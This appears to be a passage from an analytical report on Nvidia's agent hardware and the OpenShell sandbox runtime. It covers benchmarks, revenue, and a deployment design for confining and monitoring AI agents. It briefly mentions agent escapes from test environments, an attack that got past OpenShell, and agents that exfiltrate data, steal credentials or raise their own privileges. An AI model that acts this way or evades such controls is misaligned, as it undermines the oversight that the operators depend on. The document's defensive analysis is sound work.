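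In its test, CoreWeave probably timed only the CPU's part of the agent loop, or a loop with very little model time. If model time had made up half the loop, then by the same arithmetic the CPU would have had to be nine times as fast to make the whole loop 1.8 times as fast.

Quick sandbox startup matters much more when an agent creates many subagents, or when training runs open and discard thousands of sandboxes, than when an agent works for an hour in one sandbox.

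### Where the 30-fold figure comes from

According to Gibson, Nvidia's October release says the NVL72 has "30x higher throughput per megawatt" on agent workloads, without giving a baseline. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) had already given the figure in August, as an upper limit measured against the GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's previous rack. For that measurement, Nvidia ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, a set of recorded coding sessions from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had not yet reviewed the results.

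The August measurement didn't include Vera's work on tool calls. It covers only how efficiently the rack generates a model's output, so it doesn't mean a company could complete 30 times as many agent tasks with the same power.

A November benchmark allows a closer check. MLPerf Endpoints, from the industry group MLCommons, tests systems on coding and business workflows and checks the tool calls that the models generate. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, published these details for the Kimi K3 model, with the Vera Rubin result still provisional:

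| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 48 | 32 |
| Requests handled at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second, per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Time to first token (90% of requests were faster) | 2.3 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |
| Tokens per second, per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

The last row shows an advantage of about 11 times. Per GPU, the advantage is about 28 times, but the newer system also used about 2.5 times as much power per GPU. The comparison required at least 50 tokens per second for each user. The GB300 run exceeded that minimum by more than the newer system did, and its users waited half as long for the first token.

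Across three models, Nvidia reports 5 to 10 times the throughput per kilowatt. CoreWeave measured up to 10 times with DeepSeek R1, but against the GB200, which is older than the GB300. Its chart shows the largest gap at intermediate response speeds, so the ratio depends partly on how fast each user needs responses. A data center planner would be safer assuming a gain of 5 to 10 times than 30 times.

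### Independent tests and AMD's reply

The Linux hardware site Phoronix published the first outside benchmarks of Vera in May. HotHardware reports that Vera averaged about 11% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P. The 11% lead is good but far from double. Phoronix chose the tests in collaboration with Nvidia, according to Scientific Computing World's *Nvidia highlights Vera CPU performance in early Phoronix benchmarks*. The tests covered general work such as compiling, Python and databases.

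Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center*, from 30 October, found that Vera led in Python performance and memory bandwidth. Both should help agents, since many of their tools use Python. The site noted that no standard benchmark yet measures a CPU's effect on a complete agent task.

In June, AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) ranked the chips very differently. AMD estimated that a 100-kilowatt rack of its 192-core EPYC 9965 chips would do 2.37 times as much work as a Vera rack, and that a rack of Intel's Xeon 6980P chips would do 1.46 times as much. The estimates are averages across six general server workloads, including web serving and databases.

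AMD estimated Vera's performance by multiplying results for Grace by 1.63, a factor based on the Phoronix tests, rather than testing Vera itself. The resulting comparison with Intel looks doubtful because it implies that a two-processor Xeon server does about 1.7 times the work of a comparable Vera server, whereas Phoronix found Vera well ahead of the same Xeon. The workloads differ, but AMD's method may still underrate Vera.

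AMD counts the total work a rack does, which favors chips with many cores, while Nvidia emphasizes how quickly each core finishes a step. An operator running thousands of background agents that nobody is waiting for might do better with AMD's chip. Vera makes more sense when delays would keep a person waiting or leave an expensive GPU idle. Intel doesn't appear to have published a reply.

### What the hardware adds to security

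| Part | Effect on speed | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Its checks use some CPU time | Limits files, connections and credentials |
| Vera CPU | Runs tools and starts sandboxes faster | None that OpenShell depends on |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Generates model output faster | Encrypts data and verifies the system |
| BlueField-4 with Sentry | Can take security work off the CPU | Monitors and isolates agents from outside the host |

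OpenShell does not need Vera. The limits it places on agents rely on Linux, which runs on many makers' processors, and Nvidia says OpenShell can be extended to Arm and Intel chips. AMD's server chips run the same kind of programs as Intel's, so OpenShell should work on them too, but Nvidia's October compatibility list doesn't confirm this because it covers operating systems and clouds, not processors.

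Speed may help security indirectly. If sandboxes start quickly, an operator can more easily create a fresh one for every task or take on the extra work of running a microVM.

The NVL72's own security feature is confidential computing, which encrypts data as it moves between chips and lets a customer verify that nobody has tampered with the system. Nvidia offers it for shared and cloud systems, where the customer can't assume the infrastructure is trustworthy (Nvidia, 2026). It could protect the billing code from someone at the cloud company, but it wouldn't stop the billing agent from sending that code to the wrong place.

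The rack's density also affects containment. StorageReview lists 64 BlueField-4 cards in the 256-CPU rack, one for every four CPUs. With one environment per core, each card would serve about 350 agents. A fault in one card, or a quarantine of everything behind it, could interrupt hundreds of jobs.

### How far a buyer depends on Nvidia

Vera uses the Arm instruction set, so a company moving from x86 needs Arm versions of its agents' tools. Many common programs already have Arm versions. Coutand reports that the database company ClickHouse ran its standard software on Vera without special tuning. But if the billing system runs on x86 servers, an agent on Vera would be testing a different build, so the company should repeat the final tests on x86.

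Buyers can use Vera and Rubin chips alongside x86 processors. Oracle made standalone Vera CPUs generally available in its cloud in October and also plans to attach Rubin GPUs to servers with Intel Xeon 6 processors, according to *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026). Modal is adding Vera CPUs but keeping its x86 machines, according to *Modal taps Nvidia Vera CPUs after firm's internal tests show 2x throughput* (Tom's Hardware).

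Vera could reduce a large buyer's dependence on AMD and Intel, which StorageReview notes may struggle to supply enough fast CPUs on time. The cost is harder to judge. Burke writes that Vera's premium price has to be justified by a lower total cost of ownership, and that Nvidia had claimed this saving without publishing the figures.

Replacing Vera with another CPU would mostly mean rebuilding software images, since OpenShell's policies don't depend on the processor. Replacing BlueField-4 would be harder, because a buyer would need a different system for out-of-band monitoring.

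## Nvidia's case that agents will be the main data-center workload

Faster processors for agents are worth buying only if companies run a great many agents, and Nvidia expects them to. Gibson reports that in the October release Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said enterprises were preparing to deploy "billions of AI agents". Huang has since stepped down, and chief financial officer Colette Kress is interim CEO, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

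Nvidia's results show that demand for AI computing is growing very quickly. They don't show how much of the growth comes from agents.

### The argument as Nvidia makes it

In its October technical post, Nvidia describes agents that can work for hours, use files, tools and the internet, and start other agents to help, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. After Huang's June keynote in Taipei, SiliconANGLE (2026) described the hardware for this work as GPUs for thinking, CPUs for tools, DPUs for security, and storage for memory. If companies run more agents, demand for all four should grow.

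Long tasks also add risk, because over several hours an agent may download code, build new tools and ask for more privileges. Nvidia concludes that an agent can't govern itself. Long tasks are therefore Nvidia's reason for selling both more computing and more control over agents.

Kerravala's *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product* (2026) reports that in Berlin, Huang said little about chips and described AI as a manufacturing industry with data centers as its factories. Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt AI factory costs about $50 billion and should earn about $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay would lose about $10 billion. TBR's *From Ecosystem to Execution, NVIDIA Shapes How AI Is Built and Run* similarly says that companies are starting to treat AI equipment as a production asset, and that Nvidia links the tokens this equipment generates to revenue.

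Huang's calculation assumes that customers will buy the factory's full output from its first day. It also counts revenue rather than profit, and some of the $10 billion would merely arrive later unless the hardware became obsolete on a fixed date. Nvidia expects enough customers because of agents, but the calculation would be the same for a factory that sold chatbot answers at the same price.

### What "billions of agents" would require

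Huang's phrase has no date attached, and it doesn't say how busy each agent would be. That makes an enormous difference to the hardware. At Nvidia's rating of 22,500 environments per Vera rack, about one per core, or at Daytona's 23 per core, one billion agents would need:

| How the billion agents work | Vera racks needed |
|---|---|
| All active at once, one per core | About 44,000 |
| Each active one hour a day, one per core | About 1,900 |
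| Each active one hour a day, 23 per core | About 80 |

The last two rows assume that the work spreads evenly over the day. None of the rows includes the GPUs that run the models.

Nvidia's own use of agents is still far from this scale. Its blog describes "hundreds of autonomous AI agents" that help its engineering, software and operations teams. Even at 1,000 agents per company, it would take a million companies to reach one billion. Elsewhere, Nvidia credits its software agents with over 18 years of development work in just over a year, roughly the output of 18 full-time developers. That is useful but small for a company with tens of thousands of employees, although newer agents may do more.

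An agent can also be valuable without using much computing. Nvidia says its supply-chain agents cut the time for daily allocation planning from three hours to 10 minutes. A company might pay well for such agents and still need very little hardware to run them.

### Whether agents account for the growth in demand

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of it. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, splits the data-center figure by type of customer. "Hyperscale" customers are the largest cloud and internet companies. The year-earlier figures below follow from the reported growth rates:

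| Data-center customers | A year earlier | Latest quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | About $35 billion | $60.1 billion | About 71% |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | About $16 billion | $47.5 billion | 195% |
| Total | About $51 billion | $107.6 billion | 110% |

Customers outside the hyperscale group accounted for more than half of the increase. This growth could reflect ordinary companies starting to deploy agents in large numbers, but it could also come mostly from specialist AI clouds, which belong to the same group and may rent their machines to laboratories for training models.

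Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that Nvidia doesn't report revenue from training and inference (running a finished model) separately. Even separate figures wouldn't show how much revenue comes from agents, because agents use inference when they work, but laboratories also run them during training, when a model practices on thousands of tasks.

Blackwood also reports that CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius have Vera Rubin racks in operation. These purchases are weak evidence of demand for agents because Nvidia advertises the NVL72 as suitable for every stage of training as well as inference. A cloud company could buy one for agents and use it for something else. Sales of standalone Vera CPUs would be a better indicator, though those chips can also run databases and other ordinary programs.

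The companies that run models are better placed to measure agents' share, since they can identify requests that include tool calls, but the result would depend on what they counted. If an agent's context grew steadily from 30,000 to 200,000 tokens over 300 responses, roughly as in Nvidia's test sessions, the model would read about 34.5 million tokens of context. A system that stored its earlier calculations would process only about 200,000 of those as new text. Agents could therefore make up most of the tokens that models read but a much smaller share of the computing.

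Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter, 12% more than in the last one. Because the current quarter has an extra week, weekly revenue would rise by only about 4%. Nvidia has also raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it is clearly willing to risk its own money on continued growth. But the revenue forecast covers all of its sales and doesn't show what share of data-center work agents will do.

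Some agents may not use a data center for their main work. In *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, Delgado (2026) promotes OpenShell together with Nvidia's RTX Spark, DGX Spark and DGX Station machines, and says a cluster of eight DGX Sparks can run large models locally. In an account of a Dell conference in May, Nvidia cites a Dell survey in which 67% of AI workloads ran outside the cloud. That category includes companies' own sites and rented space in shared data centers, so the figure doesn't show that two-thirds of AI work has left data centers. The survey also appears to count workloads rather than the amount of computing, which would give an assistant on a laptop the same weight as a large training run.

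### Whether CPUs become the bottleneck

Nvidia has better support for its claim about CPUs, at least for coding agents, whose compiling and testing takes up a larger share of each task as GPUs get faster. A rough calculation shows how many CPUs a data center might need. In Nvidia's November benchmark, 32 Rubin GPUs handled 1,024 requests at once, so a full NVL72 with 72 GPUs might handle about 2,300. Suppose its users are all agents like the billing agent, which spends 60% of its time on the model and 40% on compiling and testing:

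```text
2,304 requests at once ÷ 0.6 = 3,840 agents per NVL72
22,500 environments per Vera rack ÷ 3,840 = about 6 NVL72 racks
```

One Vera rack could then host the agents for about six NVL72 racks. If the agents spent 80% of their time on the CPU, each NVL72 rack could serve 11,520 of them, and one Vera rack would host the agents for only about two NVL72 racks.

Demand for CPUs should grow with demand for model output, but the ratio of CPUs to output depends heavily on the work. An agent that mostly reads and writes text would need far fewer CPUs than one that compiles large programs. To test the claim properly, an operator would have to measure how long GPUs wait for tools in a service that has other requests to process.

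### Whether customers are waiting for control

Waters (2026), in *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents*, calls trust one of the biggest sticking points in enterprise AI. This is plausible, especially after the escapes from test environments that preceded the September launch. A bank, for example, has good reason not to give an agent access to customer accounts until it can limit what the agent does. But Waters makes the point as a general observation, without data on how many companies have delayed a purchase.

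Nvidia's revenue suggests that worries about control haven't held back AI spending overall. Data-center revenue grew by 110% in the quarter that ended four days after the Berlin announcement, so the full architecture can have contributed almost nothing to that growth. Huang had already described demand as "parabolic" in May, well before Sentry's launch.

Both could be true if AI laboratories and cloud companies are buying as fast as they can while more cautious businesses wait. Better controls would then bring those businesses into a market that is already growing quickly. That would be a good reason for Nvidia to invest in security, but it is a weaker claim than saying that wide deployment depends on security.

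### How free software leads to paid hardware

Nvidia gives OpenShell away for free. Once a company has written policies and built its agents around the runtime, Nvidia can offer hardware that makes the same setup faster or harder to attack. Nvidia calls the Open Agent Safety Platform an "open reference system design" on the OpenShell product page. Anyone can read the design, but its out-of-band monitoring requires BlueField-4, which only Nvidia makes.

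Control also helps Nvidia sell its other products, because a company whose security team refuses to approve agents has no reason to buy GPUs or CPUs for them. If a free runtime wins that approval, the resulting hardware sales could be worth many times what Nvidia spends on it. Kerravala points out that Nvidia was not known as a security company, though it had long made security products for other companies to build on, and that the September platform put security at the center of its AI strategy.

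OpenShell could also influence which models a company uses. *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026) describes a "Privacy Router" in the March version, which routed an agent's material to a local or outside model according to the organization's rules. It could remove personal details first, using technology from Gretel, a company Nvidia bought in 2025. Nvidia packaged this with its own Nemotron models. A customer that keeps sensitive work on local models needs local hardware to run them, which Nvidia also sells.

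Nvidia's security argument can be sound even though the company has a commercial motive for making it. A serious accident involving agents would hurt Nvidia's sales, so the company has an interest in effective controls. But it wants those controls to lead to more deployment, while a buyer should be just as willing to conclude that some jobs are unsuitable for agents.

### The Vera RTX PRO Server and the 200-fold claim

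On 1 December, at GTC Washington, D.C., Nvidia extended the case from running agents to speeding up their tools. It introduced the Vera RTX PRO Server, which Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will offer. Nvidia says the server is up to 200 times faster than x86 servers, under these conditions:

- The agent has to use tools that Nvidia has accelerated with CUDA-X, its collection of software libraries for GPUs.
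- The x86 servers in the comparison have only CPUs.
- The figure is an upper limit.

The claim therefore mostly compares GPUs with CPUs on work that suits GPUs. It provides little information about Vera's own speed, and an x86 server with similar GPUs might nearly match the result. The billing agent's compiling and testing would probably gain nothing from CUDA-X.

As with a faster CPU, the effect on a whole task is much smaller. Suppose an agent that analyzes sales data spends six minutes on the model, three on a large database query and one on other tools. If CUDA-X makes the query 200 times faster, the query takes about one second and the task falls from 10 minutes to about seven. If the query were only 20 times faster, the task would take about eight seconds longer than it would at 200 times faster.

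The server also complicates Nvidia's argument about CPUs, because CPUs become less of a bottleneck if more tools move to GPUs. Nvidia sells both, so it gains either way.

At the same event, Nvidia announced "agent skills", which are instructions that teach agents to use tools such as the CUDA-X libraries. Nvidia says they help agents perform tasks with "60% more accuracy". The announcement's summary doesn't give the starting rate, but if the gain is relative, an agent that succeeded half the time would now succeed 80% of the time.

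The skills may matter more commercially than the server. In June, Nvidia (2026) had already included CUDA-X libraries with agent skills in its Agent Toolkit, which it presented as an open-source foundation for companies. A programmer's choice of library affects one program, but skills could lead thousands of agents to choose Nvidia's libraries by default, and each choice would create work for an Nvidia GPU.

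### An open standard or a product launch

Analysts noticed early that OpenShell might matter beyond Nvidia's own products. SiliconANGLE's *The $1T infrastructure war* (2026) called the Agent Toolkit one of the key stories of Huang's March keynote, although he spent only about two minutes of the two-and-a-half-hour talk on it.

Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, asked whether OpenShell was an open standard or a product launch. He thought it could become a shared foundation for agents, as Linux and Kubernetes did in their own fields. The Apache 2.0 license lets cloud companies and rival toolmakers build OpenShell into their products without negotiating with Nvidia. OpenShell can also run competitors' agents, including Claude Code and Codex, without changes. The commercial consequence, in Ashley's view, is that Nvidia will control the boundary around work done by other companies' models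 if companies adopt OpenShell widely.

Ashley said the outcome would depend on whether Nvidia supplied outside security audits, examples from regulated industries and better tools for observing agents. He warned that if OpenShell stalled, someone else could copy the code and make that version the standard. Futurum discloses that it does paid work for many technology companies, including some that his article covers.

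Kerravala puts more weight on the business strategy. He says the Berlin product launches together show Nvidia moving from selling AI's most important component to selling "the operating model for AI".

Nvidia's answer, given while OpenShell was still a preview, is that it is "building in the open with the community and its partners". Some later developments support this. OpenShell has left preview and is adopting Amazon's Cedar language, and Red Hat has published an attack that got past OpenShell. But Red Hat's test isn't the independent audit that Ashley wanted.

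The open license lets others copy OpenShell, but it doesn't determine who makes decisions about the project, and Nvidia publishes the code from its own GitHub account. Kubernetes became a shared standard after Google gave it to an independent foundation. A similar transfer of OpenShell would be much stronger evidence of Nvidia's intentions than the license is. Nvidia's agreement to acquire Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing open models, doesn't clarify those intentions, because it would increase both the company's investment in open software and its influence over it.

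Ashley expected the practice of putting controls outside the agent's process to spread whether or not OpenShell did. That already seems to be happening. In October, Ashley and a colleague reviewed Google's Agent Compute Engine, whose sandbox also keeps credentials out of the agent's reach. The most likely result may be several competing versions of this approach, with OpenShell as one free option and BlueField-4 with Sentry remaining an Nvidia product.

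## How an organization would deploy it and who has adopted it

Nvidia's deployment guide for builders, the *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design*, is older than the architecture it now supports. Nvidia last updated the guide on 1 June 2026, before the Berlin announcement and before the supervisor moved out of the sandbox. It describes BlueField as an optional, future addition.

A company following the guide today would have to leave out Sentry, the hardware monitor. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Starts OpenShell Work and Plans NVIDIA Sentry Link* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects Sentry to be available in early 2027, months after it called the architecture "available now" in October.

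### The laptop displays the work

An agent on an employee's laptop can use that laptop's network access and any passwords stored there, and it stops when the laptop goes to sleep. Nvidia's design moves the agent to a virtual machine that the company manages, with one machine per user. The employee connects to that machine and sees the work through a browser, code editor or terminal on the laptop, which Nvidia's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* calls "a presentation layer".

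Employees can still write code on their laptops as usual. For agents, Nvidia's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* describes two kinds of workspace, based on what security engineers call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and the ability to send data out. An agent with all three can be used to steal data. The corporate workspace restricts where data can go. The public workspace allows wide internet access but keeps the agent away from company data. The billing agent needs private code, so it belongs in a corporate workspace. Neither workspace prevents an agent from deleting something it is allowed to change.

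Nvidia insists on virtual machines because an agent's main ability is running arbitrary code. Nvidia's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* calls containers insufficient because they share a kernel. That position is more cautious than Nvidia's *Which agent sandbox lets me build a multi-tenant platform* (2026), which in March described sandboxes sharing a gateway as "completely isolated from each other at the data plane". A company can follow both by sharing the gateway and giving each user a separate virtual machine.

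### Phase I secures the outside of the machine

Nvidia assumes the company already patches and monitors its virtual machines. Nvidia's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* then gives five steps for the first phase:

1. Give each user a virtual machine built from an approved image.
2. Require single sign-on, which lets employees use their normal company account and lets the company withdraw access in one place.
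3. Block all network traffic except to approved destinations.
4. Require a person to approve any action that changes a system, such as merging code or updating a ticket.
5. Send all logs to one place.

An access broker checks the employee's identity at login and opens a short session to the workspace. According to Nvidia's *Reference Architecture*, the agent's traffic to internal company systems also goes through the broker, which drops a session within seconds if the company revokes the user's access. Any other route into the workspace would defeat much of the design, so the company has to check that none exists.

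Phase I doesn't require any Nvidia product and is a sensible place to start, but its controls are coarse. An ordinary firewall rule that allows connections to GitHub doesn't distinguish a download from a deletion, and the agent may still be able to read real access keys inside the machine.

### Phase II adds controls inside it

In the second phase, the organization runs the agent in OpenShell "or equivalent" inside the virtual machine. This adds file limits, rules about requests and a proxy that holds the real credentials. The phase also requires signed policies and, before every action, a check that the rules are active.

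Nvidia's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation* describes how a policy would reach the agent. Someone edits the policy in Git, where colleagues can review the change. The company signs the approved version, and the workspace receives it as a read-only file. A small program in the virtual machine then checks the signature and loads the policy through OpenShell's commands, because replacing the file alone wouldn't reliably change the rules in force.

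The signature establishes who released a policy and that nobody has altered it since, not that its rules are sound.

Neither the user nor the agent can add a network destination while the agent works; the platform team has to change the approved list. This is stricter than OpenShell's policy advisor and closes the gap that automatic approval leaves, but it causes delays. If the billing agent needs an unlisted package source at midnight, it probably has to wait until morning.

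Whether Phase II "survives an in-VM-OS compromise", as Nvidia's overview claims, depends on where the deploying organization puts the controls. Nvidia's *Security And Governance Model* makes the narrower claim that the credential proxy *can* run where an attacker with root access to the workspace wouldn't obtain its secrets. Its version for regulated industries places the proxy outside the virtual machine, which also makes sense for other companies whose agents use valuable credentials.

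### Who authorized the agent, and for what

Registering an agent establishes that it exists, and a separate delegation record states what it may do on one job. Nvidia's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* defines this record as a signed link between the agent's authority and a sponsor, the person responsible for the agent. The record covers the task, resources, tools, duration and approval mode, and the sponsor can revoke it.

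A record for the billing agent might look like this, with field names invented for the example:

```yaml
sponsor: dana.reed@acme.example
agent: billing-agent-07
task: Fix the rounding fault in ticket 41
resources:
  read: [acme/billing, tickets/41]
  write: [acme/billing-drafts]
  propose_changes: [acme/billing, tickets/41]
tools: [git, pytest, ticket-client]
starts: 2026-12-07T09:00:00Z
expires: 2026-12-07T17:00:00Z
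approval_mode: human-review-on-writes
signature: added by the company's signing service
```

The agent can never have more authority than its sponsor. If Dana Reed can't open payroll tickets, neither can an agent working for her.

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read ticket 41 | Allowed |
| Read ticket 42 | Refused, since the record doesn't cover it |
| Push a fix to `billing-drafts` | Allowed, since this is the agent's own space |
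| Merge the fix into `acme/billing` | Waits for a person |
| Close ticket 41 | Waits for a person |
| Read the code at 17:05 | Refused, since the record has expired |

Nvidia's *Agent Blueprint Patterns* recommends letting an agent write to its own branch or repository and propose changes from there. A separate repository is easier to enforce in OpenShell because each repository has its own URL path, which a rule can match. Git puts the branch name in the body of a push, so a rule about the path can't distinguish one branch from another. A company that prefers branches should protect the main branch in GitHub.

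Nvidia's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* requires three separate layers to allow an action, so the record alone isn't enough. The network must allow the destination, the service must accept the credential, and the agent must have permission for that type of action. If the GitHub key is read-only, the push fails regardless of what Dana has signed.

An approval can also arrive after the record has expired, for example if the agent asks to close the ticket at 16:50 and the reviewer doesn't return until the next morning. The company needs a rule for this, such as having the sponsor renew the record or letting the reviewer close the ticket themselves.

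The delegation record seems to be one of the less finished parts of the design. Nvidia's security page lists agent registration and short-lived credentials as implemented, but not the delegation record. Nvidia also says that ODIS, a proposed open standard for exchanging identity and delegation information, is not yet stable. OpenShell's policies mainly describe files, processes and network access, so a company may need to build software that turns each record into rules and withdraws those rules on time.

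### What the company has to supply

| Matter | What Nvidia's design provides | What the company has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A way to use existing single sign-on | The identity system, and a decision on who may run autonomous agents |
| Secrets and signatures | A credential proxy and a signing process | The store for real keys, and the authority behind the signatures |
| Sensitive data | A requirement to classify data before turning on agents | The classification, including which models may receive which data |
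| Policies | A format and sample workflows | The destinations, files and actions each job needs |
| Exceptions | A rule that agents can't grant their own | Someone to approve them, and a date when each one ends |
| Logs | A common format, sent to the company's security system | How long to keep them and who may read them |
| Alerts | A switch that stops a workspace | People to investigate, and rules for using the switch |

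Writing the policies is probably the largest job. Nvidia offers sample workflows, which it calls blueprints, for tasks such as coding, sorting tickets and responding to system alerts. Each one needs an owner, a review schedule and an incident contact. A company can copy the coding blueprint, but only its own staff know what access their work requires, such as whether the billing tests need the production database.

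Deciding how long to keep logs is hard because an investigator may need records from months before anyone noticed an attack, but those records can contain customer details that the company may have a legal duty to delete.

Nvidia expects agents to keep working while their users are offline, so an organization needs staff to respond to alerts outside office hours. Someone on the night shift must have the authority to stop the billing agent's machine without asking Dana. Rebuilding the machine from a clean image removes malware from its operating system but can also destroy evidence, so the security team should save a copy of the machine first.

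### Approval fatigue

Human approval protects a company only if people read what they approve. If 200 agents each make six requests a day and a proper review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes 40 hours a day, which is full-time work for five people. Reviewers with other jobs will soon start approving requests without reading them.

Nvidia's design reduces the number of review requests by letting agents read, search and draft without review when their inputs are trusted and a person will use the result. Untrusted data always requires review. Under a strict reading, that includes tickets written by customers, which a billing agent would handle. The company has to decide what counts as trusted, and a very cautious definition could give its reviewers more requests than they can handle.

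The billing agent can also reduce the number of reviews by combining an afternoon's edits into one pull request, a proposed set of code changes that developers already expect to review. Approvals for closing tickets or sending messages are more likely to be new work. Nvidia's reviews don't have to happen while the agent is running, so a reviewer can handle several together, though people are also tempted to approve a long list all at once.

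In separate security guidance, Nvidia says an action that breaks the isolation rules should need the user's approval every time, and that allowing it once and then letting it repeat is "not an adequate control". But OpenShell's approvals of new network destinations remain in force, which this guidance warns against. Asking every time would worsen approval fatigue, so it is usually better to write a narrow permanent rule for routine actions, refuse dangerous ones outright and ask a person only about the cases in between.

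Under Nvidia's design, the person who approves a change also becomes accountable for it. This is fair only if their employer gives them enough time and information to reject changes.

### Running many agents at once

Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?*, written while OpenShell was an alpha release, asks which of a company's 200 agents called the payments server last Tuesday, and under whose authority. At the time, OpenShell kept a separate log for each sandbox, had no built-in identity for agents, and left communication between agents to other software. The question is a good one, though Tigera sells a product that fills these gaps.

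Secure Agent Workspace records four identities for every action: the sponsor, the workspace, the agent and the individual tool call. With central logs, an investigator could trace a payment request to the agent that made it and then to its sponsor. This works only for agents the company knows about, so an agent that an employee starts on an unmanaged laptop leaves no such trail.

When each user has one virtual machine, that user's agents may share a kernel. If Dana runs a billing agent and a documentation agent, each can have its own OpenShell sandbox. An agent that escapes its sandbox could still reach her other agent, though not a colleague's. A company could give particularly risky jobs their own machine.

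Keeping every workspace running also wastes computing capacity when most agents are waiting. *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) describes Agent Substrate, a Google-led project for Kubernetes that saves an idle agent's environment, releases its computing capacity and restores the environment later. Nvidia and Google are working to integrate Agent Substrate with OpenShell.

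### Where it runs

Nvidia names many compatible platforms, but its instructions for the workspace are much more detailed for some than for others:

| Platform | What Nvidia provides |
|---|---|
| Red Hat OpenShift, on a company's own servers | A full reference implementation |
| Microsoft Azure | Deployment steps, including firewall, identity and key storage |
| Amazon and Google clouds | Named as compatible in October |
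| Canonical's and SUSE's Linux and Kubernetes | Named as compatible in October |
| Windows | Support through Microsoft Execution Containers |
| DGX Spark and DGX Station | A place in the design as workstations beside a user's desk |

Windows needs separate testing because Landlock and seccomp are Linux features. Tigera describes the alpha release as running on Windows through WSL 2, which provides a Linux environment on a Windows PC. Microsoft Execution Containers are a different way to run agents on Windows, so a policy tested on Linux may not restrict a Windows agent in the same way.

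The workspace design rules out unattended agents on laptops, but Delgado promotes RTX Spark laptops as a way to run agents locally. OpenShell can still confine a local agent, but the agent then runs on the employee's computer instead of a separate machine. The managed workspace is safer for an agent with access to valuable systems.

Nvidia's *Deployment Tiers* recommends a virtual machine without a GPU for a first trial. This setup is enough to test logins, network rules and logs with a model running elsewhere. Larger installations can share GPU servers, but operators then have to wipe GPU memory and local storage between users.

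### Who has adopted it

On 10 November, Nvidia contributed OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the nonprofit that also hosts Kubernetes. Barkley says the organizations building OpenShell into their products will govern it. This makes Nvidia's case for OpenShell as an open standard much more credible.

CNCF (2026) accepted OpenShell at its "Sandbox" stage, a name unrelated to OpenShell's own sandboxes. CNCF says this stage is for experimental projects that companies haven't yet widely tested in production. Barkley writes that "hundreds of organizations" have used OpenShell, but doesn't distinguish brief trials from daily use.

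The October partner list mixed several kinds of involvement. 凤凰网's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as participating model makers, and says that SAP and ServiceNow had announced integrations. In its 1 December release, Nvidia named ten US organizations that it said had adopted OpenShell. Sorted by what each company has done, the main names look like this:

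| Company | What it has done | Type of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | Tested OpenShell with its own virtual-machine product | Working combination |
| CrowdStrike | Started connecting its Falcon Guardian product to OpenShell | Integration under way |
| Google | Is working with Nvidia to connect OpenShell and Agent Substrate | Integration under way |
| SAP | Announced an integration | Integration announced |
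| ServiceNow | Announced an integration; OpenShell is "coming to" its Arc desktop agent | Integration announced, and on Nvidia's adopter list |
| Perplexity | OpenShell is "coming to" its Portable Computer | On Nvidia's adopter list |
| Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Rockwell Automation, Skild AI | Adopted the runtime, according to Nvidia | On Nvidia's adopter list |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Took part as model makers | Collaboration |

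Nvidia uses "adopted" loosely. It listed Perplexity and ServiceNow as adopters on the same day that Delgado wrote that OpenShell was still coming to their products. The other companies on the list may be further along, but the release's summary doesn't include what each one runs or how many agents it has.

CrowdStrike's own announcement separates current work from plans. EconoTimes reports that the company had begun its OpenShell integration by 22 October, but its connection to Sentry was only planned and had no delivery date. CrowdStrike also had an earlier joint security blueprint with Nvidia, which its chief business officer promoted in SecurityBrief UK as a way to deploy agents "with confidence and control". That statement shows commercial support but is not evidence of performance.

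Some partners describe their work with OpenShell on their own sites. Cisco's *Enterprise Autonomous Agents* describes using the company's AI Defense product with OpenShell, but its example is a fictional security emergency. Red Hat tested OpenShell in July, which is firmer evidence than a fictional example.

Anthropic and OpenAI are on the partner list, but that does not mean either company runs its own agents in OpenShell or guarantees how its models will behave there. A customer can confine Claude Code or Codex in OpenShell without Anthropic or OpenAI adopting it.

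## Which failures the combined layers can and cannot stop

In its overview of OpenShell 0.1.7, Nvidia lists four threats that the runtime counters: an agent sends data to unauthorized places, steals credentials, calls unapproved model providers or raises its own privileges. In each case the agent tries to exceed its access, and the combined layers should handle such attempts well. They are much weaker when an agent does harm with access it is meant to have, or when the policy is wrong.

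The following comparison assumes the full data-center design, including Sentry. It is reasoning from how the parts work, not a set of test results.

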